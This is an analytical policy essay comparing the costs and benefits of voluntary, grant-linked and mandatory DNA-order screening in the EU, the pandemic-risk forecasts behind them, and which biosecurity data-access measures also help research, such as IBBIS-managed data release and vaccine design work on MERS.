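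Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Most expected harm comes from pandemics, and most of the damage is death and illness. RAND estimates how many years of healthy life people would lose and puts a standard price on each year.

About half of the modelled risk comes from accidents and half from attacks. About half of the accident risk comes from laboratories that already have permission to handle dangerous pathogens. Screening would not prevent those accidents, but it would prevent almost all the others. Some of the simulated attackers know nothing about screening, while others try to get round it.

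The spreadsheet has more than 200 inputs, and many are little better than informed guesses. RAND therefore gave each uncertain input a range of possible values and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked a random value from every range, calculated the result and repeated this 1,000 times. The published figures are averages over those runs, with a range that leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of results.

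The model covers ten years and discounts future costs and benefits by 4% a year, so €100 in ten years counts as about €68 today. Repeating the simulation with new random numbers moved individual estimates by about 5–10% but did not change the ranking of the three policies. The ranking could still be wrong if the ranges from which those numbers were drawn are wrong.

### The three policies compared

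| Yearly average over ten years | Voluntary guidance | Grant conditions | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | €38m | €140m | €660m |
| Benefit from fewer accidents | €100m | €550m | €1.8bn |
| Benefit from fewer attacks | €75m | €370m | €2.3bn |
| Total benefit | €180m | €920m | €4.1bn |
| Net benefit | €140m | €780m | €3.5bn |
| Range of net benefit | −€40m to €720m | −€70m to €3.25bn | −€400m to €14bn |
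| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |

RAND's summary gives higher net benefits of €193m, €1.1bn and €4.6bn a year, but these are estimates for 2036, the year with the highest net benefits in the model. They exceed the ten-year averages by about 30–40%. The return per euro for 2036 is less misleading because costs are also highest that year. The mandate returns about €5.60 for every €1 in 2036, compared with €6.20 on average.

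Moving from voluntary guidance to grant conditions would add €102m to the yearly cost and €740m to the benefit, or about €7 of benefit for each extra euro of cost. Moving from grant conditions to a mandate would add another €520m of cost and almost €3.2bn of benefit, or about €6 for each extra euro. Given the uncertainty, the difference between €7 and €6 is far too small to mean much. If these figures are right, a government that thinks grant conditions are worthwhile has little economic reason not to adopt a mandate.

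A mandate prevents about three times as much accident harm as grant conditions do, and six times as much attack harm. Accidents fall in proportion to the number of extra orders checked, but a determined attacker struggles only when few careless suppliers are left. IFP similarly thinks that roughly 80% of providers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. Costs also rise steeply as coverage grows, so the return per euro stays about the same.

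The share of attacks stopped is also uncertain, ranging from 23% to 49% for the mandate, 2% to 11% for grant conditions and 0% to 3% for voluntary guidance. Most of the attacks that succeed despite the mandate use DNA from outside the EU. RAND also assumes that the mandate would bind researchers as well as providers, so a European laboratory could face penalties for buying from a foreign company that does not screen. A law that covered only providers might stop fewer attacks.

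### Who would pay for a mandate

| Cost of the mandate | Yearly average | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research lost, delayed or moved abroad | €310m | 46% |
| Providers' screening | €270m | 40% |
| Researchers' compliance work | €69m | 10% |
| Enforcement by national governments | €17m | 3% |
| EU administration | €1.5m | Under 1% |

Public administration costs €11m a year for voluntary guidance, €16m for grant conditions and €19m for a mandate. The cost to everyone else rises far more, from about €26m for guidance to about €650m for a mandate. Administration is therefore only about 3% of a mandate's total cost, and a finance ministry that looked only at its own budget would find a mandate cheap, whether or not it was good value for the country.

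A legal duty to screen also gives providers indirect costs that voluntary screening does not, for lawyers, audits and management time. RAND estimates these at roughly one to three times the direct cost of screening, based on a Canadian government study of regulation. That study covered businesses in general, so the estimate may not fit DNA companies.

If providers passed on all their costs, the full cost of ordering DNA, including researchers' own paperwork, would rise by about 20%. DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2%.

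### The research that screening might prevent

Lost research is the mandate's largest cost and one of the hardest to estimate. Providers might wrongly reject orders, some researchers might avoid certain work for fear of legal trouble, and others might be able to afford fewer experiments.

Wrongful rejections are a small part of the problem. Providers now reject fewer than one order in 100,000 by mistake, but they would probably become more cautious if they faced legal penalties for shipping the wrong thing. With help from compliance staff at screening companies, RAND estimated that providers would flag 0.5–4% of orders and release 95–99% of those after review. They would then wrongly reject 0.01–0.11% of all orders.

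Far more orders would never be placed. RAND estimates that researchers in the EU would place 0.6% fewer orders under a mandate and 0.1% fewer under grant conditions, with no change under voluntary guidance. It values each lost order at €1,000 on average, with a range of €100 to €3,100. At the average value, a yearly loss of €310m equals more than 300,000 orders.

The €1,000 is an average over several possible reactions. A researcher could make the DNA in the laboratory, which takes time, or find a supplier that ignores the rules. A research group could move abroad, and the EU would lose tax revenue and well-paid jobs. Or the researcher could give up, and society would lose whatever the project might have discovered. For lost research, RAND uses an estimate that biological research brings humanity benefits worth 50 to 300 times its cost, and assigns the EU part of that benefit based on its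 share of the world economy. The mandate's result is good even with research valued this highly.

The estimate of 0.6% fewer orders is much less reliable. It is based partly on interviews, which included only three providers and one university user of synthetic DNA. The model also does not fully capture slower effects, such as new companies choosing to start elsewhere. Even so, if researchers placed 3% fewer orders, five times the estimate, the mandate's average yearly cost would rise to about €1.8bn, still less than half its benefit.

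### How much pandemic risk a mandate removes

The 35% reduction applies only to attacks that would otherwise depend on an order in the EU, so the total risk of a pandemic falls by much less.

For 2027, RAND assumes a 1% chance of a human-caused pandemic that does between €12 trillion and €28 trillion of harm to the EU. At the midpoint of €20 trillion, the expected harm that year is €200bn. The mandate's benefit in 2027 is €2.9bn, so it removes about 1.5% of the expected harm. The remaining harm comes from pandemics that start outside the EU, do not involve purchased DNA or get past the checks.

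Over ten years, the mandate's benefits add up to about €41bn, roughly the value of a one-in-500 chance of preventing a €20 trillion pandemic. The EU and its companies and researchers would pay about €6.6bn for that chance. Like fire insurance, this can be a good purchase, even though by far the most likely outcome is that no pandemic would have come through a European DNA order in those ten years anyway. Nobody could then tell from the absence of an attack whether the policy had worked.

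### When the costs would exceed the benefits

In about 7% of the simulated runs, screening costs more than it saves. RAND also calculates how far its main assumptions would have to change, one at a time, before the mandate's expected net benefit in 2036 fell to zero. The mandate would fail the test if:

- the yearly chance of a large pandemic in 2027 were below 0.06%, instead of 1%
- the harm from the events it stops were below €1 trillion
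- fewer than 20% of those covered complied
- more than 11% of current research stopped or left the EU, instead of 0.6%

RAND's own tables suggest that two of these limits are too low. Its sensitivity analysis shows that the benefits fall almost in proportion to the chance of a pandemic, with a 10% cut in that chance reducing the benefits by 9.6%. The mandate's benefit in 2036 is €5.5bn and its cost is €980m, so the two would be equal if the chance were about 0.15%, more than twice the stated limit.

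A similar calculation for lost research lowers the limit from 11% to about 7%. Each percentage point of lost orders costs roughly €720m in 2036, so about six extra points would use up the net benefit of €4.6bn. A 7% loss is still more than ten times the estimate, so this correction changes little. The correction to the pandemic risk matters much more, because some credible forecasts are close to 0.15%.

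Even if cheaper customer checks cut the providers' entire screening bill by 80%, the mandate's average return would rise only from about €6 to about €9 for every €1. Changing the risk forecast can raise or lower the return by much more.

### The forecast of a 1.5% yearly risk

The main source for the pandemic risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

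The specialists included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They were well qualified to answer, though people who attend such workshops may be more worried than most biologists.

The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked everyone to forecast the risk again under each of 13 possible advances in AI. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

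RAND treats that condition as met and describes 1.5% as the yearly chance of an event roughly as harmful as COVID-19. It then lowers the figure to 1% for 2027 and raises it as the DNA market grows. Most of the growth in orders will come from ordinary research and does not necessarily mean more attackers, so the rising benefits in later years should be read with some caution.

The first of two larger problems is that the forecast and the harm estimate cover events of different sizes. The forecast covers any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while the harm estimate is based on COVID-19, which killed millions. Some epidemics above the threshold would be far less harmful than COVID-19, although others could be worse. Multiplying the chance of the broader event by the harm of a COVID-scale one therefore probably overstates the expected loss.

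The second problem is that a forecast about an imagined advance may not hold once the advance arrives. Specialists who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030 may have pictured a model that was also much better at guiding practical work. When o3 passed the test sooner than they expected, they could reasonably have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

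A second survey supports that interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts a similar question after o3 passed the test. Here the event could also qualify by causing $1 trillion of damage, which should have made it slightly more likely. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline and a fifth of the 1.5% figure.

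The group then learned the results of the trial in which chatbots did not significantly help novices in a laboratory. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The new median was 0.2% overall and 0.1% among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results.

The mandate's return in 2036 would differ greatly between these forecasts. The calculation below keeps the cost at €980m and uses RAND's finding that benefits rise and fall almost in proportion to the risk.

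| Yearly pandemic risk in 2027 | Source of the figure | Return on each €1 in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Specialists, if AI matches top virologists | €8.30 |
| 1% | RAND's model | €5.60 |
| 0.3% | Specialists' original baseline, and the median in the second survey | €1.80 |
| 0.2% | Second survey, after the laboratory trial | €1.30 |
| 0.1% | The 15 people who predicted the trial best | €0.80 |

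The mandate still barely pays for itself at a risk of 0.2%, and it loses money at 0.1%. The simulation includes values this low but makes them less likely. About half of the runs use a risk below roughly 0.55%, but the distribution is skewed, so a few runs with very high risks raise the average benefit.

No forecast in the table is very reliable. Nobody can check the accuracy of predictions about such a rare event within a few years, and a median can hide wide disagreement. Before the second group learned the trial's results, a quarter of its members put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The forecasters' record on related questions is mixed. The specialists in the first survey expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The virologists in the second expected 40% of novices with chatbots to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only about 5% did.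 Superforecasters were closer, with a median prediction of 16%.

AI has also improved a great deal since the first survey, which could push the real risk back up. In the second survey, the median forecast rose to 1.3% when participants imagined a new trial in which half of the novices succeeded. But they predicted success rates of only 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

The specialists were more hopeful than RAND about what safeguards can do. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if governments and companies then took strong precautions, including compulsory screening in the major economies and better protection against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous help. Together, these precautions would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, compared with about 0.015 points in 2027 for the EU mandate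 in RAND's model. The two packages are very different, and nobody asked the specialists how much of the reduction would come from screening in Europe. But the contrast suggests that, although RAND's model probably uses too high a risk, its estimate of how much of that risk a European law could remove is fairly cautious.

### The UK model is not a second opinion

In December 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of screening DNA orders in Britain. According to Hovde and colleagues, it found £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. The analysis followed standard government methods and covered orders longer than 50 base pairs, the units that make up DNA. The EU model uses the same cut-off.

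RAND adapted its model from the British one, and Richard Bruns, who co-authored the RAND study, also worked on the British study. Reusing a model saves work and makes countries easier to compare, but a mistake in the shared structure, such as the way simulated attackers behave, could affect both results. Two favourable results from the same design are therefore much weaker evidence than two from separate teams using separate methods.

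Hovde and colleagues expect broadly similar results in the United States, where larger companies can spread the fixed cost of screening over more orders. This may be true, but it extends the British result to another country without testing it. A useful check would start with different assumptions about pandemic risk and how attackers get their materials. The British government has not offered one. The centre presented its analysis to the science department in January 2026, but Lord Vallance gave no view on the figures in his written answer the following month, on Parallel Parliament.

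### Whether ordinary research is a better buy

A research funder might compare these returns with those from ordinary science. *The value of public R&D* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that every £1 of civil public research and development brings £8 in net economic benefits over the long term. The £8 is higher than the £3.50 or €6 from screening, but the figures measure different things.

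| | UK public research | EU screening mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Headline return | £8 for every £1 | €6 for every €1 |
| Original cost already subtracted | Yes | No |
| Whose money counts as the £1 or €1 | The government's | Mostly providers' and researchers' |
| Period | 60 years | Ten years |
| Main benefit | Higher productivity in private companies | Less death, illness and economic damage |
| Main evidence | Studies of past research spending | Forecasts of rare events |

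Subtracting the original cost lowers the mandate's average return from about €6 to just over €5 and the British screening figure from £3.50 to £2.50, which makes research look even better by comparison.

Counting only public money reverses the ranking and puts the screening mandate ahead of research. The mandate has an average net benefit of €3.5bn a year and costs governments about €18.5m to run, so each public euro produces about €190 of net benefit. That is over 20 times the figure for research, but mainly because a mandate makes other people pay, so it does not show that screening is 20 times as good.

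The period over which benefits are counted matters almost as much. DSIT assumes that public research has no effect on productivity for six years. After that, £1 of spending raises private companies' output by about 40p a year, and the gain shrinks by 5% annually as newer ideas replace old ones. At the Treasury's usual discount rate of 3.5%, the direct effect of each £1 is worth roughly £3.90 over 60 years but £1.40 over ten. Most of the remaining benefit comes from private research that the public money attracts, which DSIT estimates at £2 for every public £1. Screening starts to protect people as soon as providers comply, so counting benefits over ten years rather than 60 favours screening over research.

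Both estimates also leave out important benefits. The £8 estimate excludes gains in health, national security and the environment because the government lacks good enough data on these for the whole research budget, so the full return on public research should be higher. The screening estimate excludes any gain in productivity or competitiveness, such as the value of clearer rules to a DNA company.

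Other protective health spending has similar returns. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) estimates that it produces £7.20 of benefit for every £1 it spends, with a range of £5 to £21. It averaged results from 117 papers, weighted by how much it spends on each type of work. Like the £8, this figure covers a large mix of activities, some of which must return much more than others.

DSIT warns against applying its £8 figure to a single programme, so a research council could not fairly use it to reject a grant for screening software. An applicant could not fairly claim a return of €6 for every €1 either, because that figure is for a law covering the whole European market. A more useful calculation would start with the cost that the grant could reduce. If a better free tool cut European providers' screening costs under a mandate by 1%, they would save about €2.7m a year, more than six times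 the most IBBIS requested to run the Common Mechanism for a year.

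## Which security investments also help research

Neither the £8 return on research nor the €6 return on screening helps a funder judge a project that promises both kinds of benefit. The evidence is often much better for one benefit than for the other.

The double benefit is strong if there is good evidence that research and security both gained. It is partial if one of the gains is small or unproven, and absent if research or security gained nothing or ended up worse off.

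### Open health data

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants for open health datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen explain that some valuable data never get collected or shared because no single institution has enough reason or capacity to pay for them. Supporters of security funding make the same argument about screening tools.

One grantee, OpenADMET, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, so that AI models can learn to predict it. The University of North Carolina will study hundreds of tumours to help scientists design personal cancer vaccines. A third project, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, most of which never appear in scientific papers.

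These are plans, but OpenADMET's research gain should be fairly easy to measure. It will run blinded competitions in which models predict laboratory results they have not seen. Organisers could also train the same model with and without the new data and compare the scores. The gain from CTD Commons will be harder to measure, because a company that avoids repeating an old mistake may never mention it.

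The grants do not improve security, and the foundation does not claim that they do. Better predictions about drugs might speed up a treatment during an outbreak, but that is true of almost any drug research, so a funder that counted this work as biosecurity would only be relabelling it.

Access controls can help research for reasons unrelated to security. A small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies pays scientists to produce data for AI models, then temporarily limits access so that they can publish or file patents first. Scientists may be more willing to share data on those terms. The foundation also removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins, which is a simple precaution, but anyone who needs those sequences has to look elsewhere.

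### Controls on pathogen data

Openness and security conflict most directly over data that could help an AI model design a more dangerous virus. The five levels of data controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would leave most biological data unrestricted, but they would affect a good deal of ordinary virology. Level 1 includes new genome sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants. Users would need managed access, and the data host would log their activity and limit how much they could download. Level 3 covers measurements such as how easily a human virus spreads. Scientists would need approval for each use of these data and would work inside a secure environment.

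A database can have light access controls and still be widely shared. GISAID, which holds influenza and other pathogen sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

EBRC (2026), a US consortium of engineering biologists, argues that managed access would help science by making it safe to open government data. Whether it would help depends on how available the data are now. Suppose 1,000 scientists would use a dataset if anyone could download it, but only 600 would if they had to apply. Under managed access, the dataset would gain 600 users if it is secret today, but lose 400 if it is already public.

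The case that controlled access to data helps both security and research is good for closed government data but poor for most new viral data, which scientists would otherwise publish openly. Common data formats might offset some of the loss to research, but a funder could pay for those without restricting access.

Controls can also cover far more than the data that justified them. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, made this complaint about a draft NIH policy that would apply the same protection to 11 types of human data, including height and weight, because NIH based it on national security rules for large, sensitive datasets. FABBS says few NIH-funded datasets pose that much risk. It represents researchers who would have to follow the policy, but its objection is reasonable, since height is much less sensitive than a genome.

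Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrow definitions, guaranteed decision deadlines and a right of appeal to avoid this problem. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and update them regularly. These measures would reduce the burden on research without creating a research benefit.

The proposal would face its hardest test in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic, applies it to the early months of 2020. The first genome of the new virus became public on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might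 have fallen into level 3 or 4.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but somebody would first have to decide that an outbreak qualified. If officials had waited for the COVID-19 pandemic declaration, the exception would have come about two months after the genome was published. An automatic rule would be faster. For example, restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people. This would reduce security somewhat, because nobody could recall the released data after the outbreak.

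### The Microsoft and IBBIS release

Microsoft researchers and their partners faced a similar choice about whether to release the data and code from a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They had found weaknesses in the software that checks DNA orders and helped its makers fix them. Other scientists needed the data and code to check and extend the work, but some of the material could also have helped a malicious buyer.

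Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise, in which the researchers sorted the material into tiers by hazard and put IBBIS in charge of access. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

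Most of the project's security benefit came from the software fixes, which were in wide use before the paper appeared. The access system also helps by keeping sensitive files from people with no good reason to have them. IBBIS could measure how well the screening works by having testers submit false applications.

The research gain is easier to see but still small. Without the system, the team would have had to publish dangerous details or leave other scientists unable to check its results. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) is one clear example of reuse. It used part of the original data to give four screening tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But largely the same team had produced the original data, so the study does not show that outsiders can get access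 and do useful work. Wittmann and colleagues also put their new sensitive data under IBBIS's control.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, but does not state the endowment's size or how many people have applied. Carter and Butchello describe the costs at an unnamed organisation with a very similar project. Its staff had already spent time on the system and expected to spend more checking every user. The organisation also expected legal fees for user agreements and advice on export controls, and thought standard templates would help.

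The cost per application depends heavily on demand. Suppose a $1 million endowment pays out 4%, or $40,000 a year. Storage and upkeep cost $25,000 a year, and each application takes $500 of staff and legal time. IBBIS could then handle 30 applications a year at about $1,300 each. If only five people applied, each application would cost $5,500. Adding datasets to the same system would spread the fixed cost, so a shared service makes more sense than a separate one for every study.

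### Secure services for health records

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a much larger secure data service, holds electronic health records on millions of patients from dozens of US healthcare organisations. O'Neil and Deacy explain in *Getting & Managing Data Access* that every researcher must apply separately for each project. Like other trusted research environments, N3C releases only results that have passed a review. Users also agree to report a data leak within two business days.

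The research gain is probably large, because few hospitals would put such records on the open internet. But the number of patients measures how much data N3C holds, and a funder deciding whether to copy N3C would need to know what researchers get out of it. The most useful figures would be the number of completed projects, the usual wait for approval, and the number of findings that changed treatment or public health advice.

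Simpler rules can make such services easier to use. UK Biobank's *Tiered access* explains that the British health database used to approve individual data fields for each project, but new applicants now choose one of three tiers, each with its own types of data and costs. This should reduce paperwork, though a small laboratory may still struggle to pay for the tier it needs.

These services mainly protect patients' privacy. A biosecurity version would be more difficult because it would have to stop both personal details and dangerous designs from leaving. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let researchers take away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A scientist could then build a useful model but not run it in their own laboratory, and colleagues elsewhere would find the model harder to check. The combined benefit to security and research is partial until someone shows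 that pathogen researchers can do good work under those conditions.

### Vaccine research before and after COVID-19

The best-documented benefit to both security and research comes from work on structure-based vaccine design that began years before COVID-19. Researchers work out the shape of a viral protein and how antibodies attach to it, then alter the protein so that it keeps the shape that best trains the immune system. Older methods relied more on trial and error.

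This approach produced the changes to the MERS spike protein that COVID-19 vaccine makers later reused. The National Academies trace that work from the laboratory to the vaccines.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | After years of laboratory work, researchers published the changes that stabilise the MERS spike protein |
| 2019 | A study in people supported the same design approach for RSV, a common respiratory virus |
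| 10 January 2020 | The genome of the new coronavirus became public |
| 15 February 2020 | Researchers published the structure of its spike protein |
| Within a year | The Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech vaccines, which use the MERS changes, received emergency authorisation |

Researchers gained a method that works on more than one virus. It also improves security, because it would be useful against a virus that someone had released deliberately. The dates are good evidence that the earlier work was ready when designers needed it.

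We can't know how much time the MERS research saved, because nobody can rerun 2020 without it, but even a short delay would have mattered. To use invented figures, if designers had needed three extra months to find the changes, and the vaccines prevented 1,000 deaths a day once in use, about 90,000 more people would have died. Early laboratory work costing a few million dollars can therefore be worth far more than its scientific results.

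Luck also played a part, since the pandemic that followed came from a family of viruses that researchers had already studied. If 20 virus families were equally likely to cause the next pandemic, a funder that had prepared for five would have only a one in four chance of having prepared for the right one. Health agencies already have good reasons to study viruses that make many people ill, so a security budget would probably add most by paying for work on dangerous families that these agencies neglect.

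Defence work can also advance research, as an emergency vaccine project did for protein design. Scientists at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design developed a COVID-19 vaccine, SKYCovione, with the help of computer design. According to the National Academies, it became the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete the final stage of clinical trials.

### Monitoring between outbreaks

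Pathogen sequencing and wastewater monitoring could offer a similar double benefit if health services use them between emergencies for diagnosis and tracking seasonal influenza. Regular use also keeps staff in practice.

Security budgets can pay much less for preparedness when the same investment also has everyday uses. Suppose a monitoring network costs $10 million a year and detects one serious new threat every 20 years. If it did nothing else, each warning would cost $200 million. If its routine data were worth $7 million a year to health services, a security budget would have to pay only the remaining $3 million a year, or $60 million per warning.

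There is less evidence for the security gain. The faster results SecureBio has promised are still a target, though one with a clear baseline. HealthMap, which searches news and other online reports for unusual illness, detected early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. This shows that automated monitoring can detect a new disease, but an early alert protects people only if officials act on it. A funder should therefore measure the time until someone investigates as well as the time until the alert.

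Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could time each step of detection and vaccine design before introducing its own tools, so that it can later show whether the tools helped.

### When security mainly costs research

Some safeguards work by making research tools worse. The developers of ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The resulting model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

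Bloomfield and colleagues cite both results as evidence that controlling data can limit dangerous abilities. But a vaccine researcher who wants to know how a virus might change needs some of the same abilities, so a lower test score means the model is safer but less useful for that research. The National Academies warn that leaving out data on harmful agents could weaken models meant for vaccine design. Leaving it out may hardly affect enzyme design. The security gain may not last, since a model may later acquire abilities it lacked at release.

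Managed access could recover some of the lost value. A developer could release one version without the sensitive data and let approved vaccine researchers use a fuller version on the developer's computers. Research would still lose something compared with full openness, but less than if nobody could use the fuller version.

A US national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies accepted a bigger restriction. It built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and its government sponsor allowed only federal agencies access to it. The agencies ask about particular scenarios, and the laboratory runs the model and briefs them on the results. This may improve emergency planning, but few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists cannot examine. A shortage of computing also limits how often the laboratory can run the model.

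Limits on fieldwork can hinder research even more. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that researchers think the ban conflicts with the network's mission. The ban might prevent accidental infections among people who catch and sample animals, but it could also leave vaccine designers knowing less about the next virus to jump to humans. To judge whether the ban is worthwhile, NIH would need to estimate both effects, much as RAND estimated the research lost to screening.

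### What a funder should measure

| Investment | Research gain | Security gain | Double benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design work on MERS | Large, with a method useful against several viruses | Large, with vaccines authorised within a year | Strong |
| Sequencing and wastewater monitoring | Likely, through routine diagnosis and disease tracking | Likely, but the promised speed is still a target | Partial |
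| Microsoft and IBBIS release | Small so far, with one follow-up by largely the same team | Likely, but untested | Partial |
| Secure health data service | Probably large | Mostly privacy | Partial |
| Managed access to closed government data | Likely, because more scientists could use it | Plausible | Partial |
| New controls on open pathogen data | A loss, apart from possible common formats | Plausible | Absent |
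| Open health datasets | Potentially large | None claimed | Absent |
| Leaving viral data out of a model | A loss for virus research | Lower scores on virus tasks | Absent |
| Epidemic model for federal agencies only | Little, because results are hard to publish | Possibly better emergency planning | Absent |
| Ban on hunting for wildlife viruses | A loss, according to researchers | Unknown | Absent |

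An investment that helps only research or only security can still be worth funding, but that one benefit has to justify it on its own. Open health data may be an excellent use of a science budget, and leaving viral data out of a model may be a sensible precaution.

Before paying for a safeguard, a funder needs to know which misuse it is meant to prevent. Carter and Olsen report that CEPI is working with the research organisation RAND to identify how people might misuse its planned AI platform, and will use the results to decide which protections to prioritise. A funder could then have testers try the most important scenarios before and after funding the protections.

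Measuring the research gain requires a comparison too. Suppose 40 laboratories want to use a new secure data service that has room for only 20 in its first year. The funder could choose the first 20 at random and compare how quickly the two groups finish similar projects. This would add little burden, since half of the laboratories would have to wait anyway. The funder should also find out how many scientists gave up before completing an application, because a count of registered users omits them.

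Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic tests of what a model can do with and without a particular dataset in its training data. The funder could score both versions on dangerous tasks and on useful ones, such as vaccine design. Suppose leaving out one dataset lowers the dangerous score by 30 points and the useful score by 3, while leaving out another lowers them by 10 and 12. The funder would have a good case for restricting only the first. The version trained on everything could be hazardous, so the tests should take place in a secure environment, which the funder should include in the budget.
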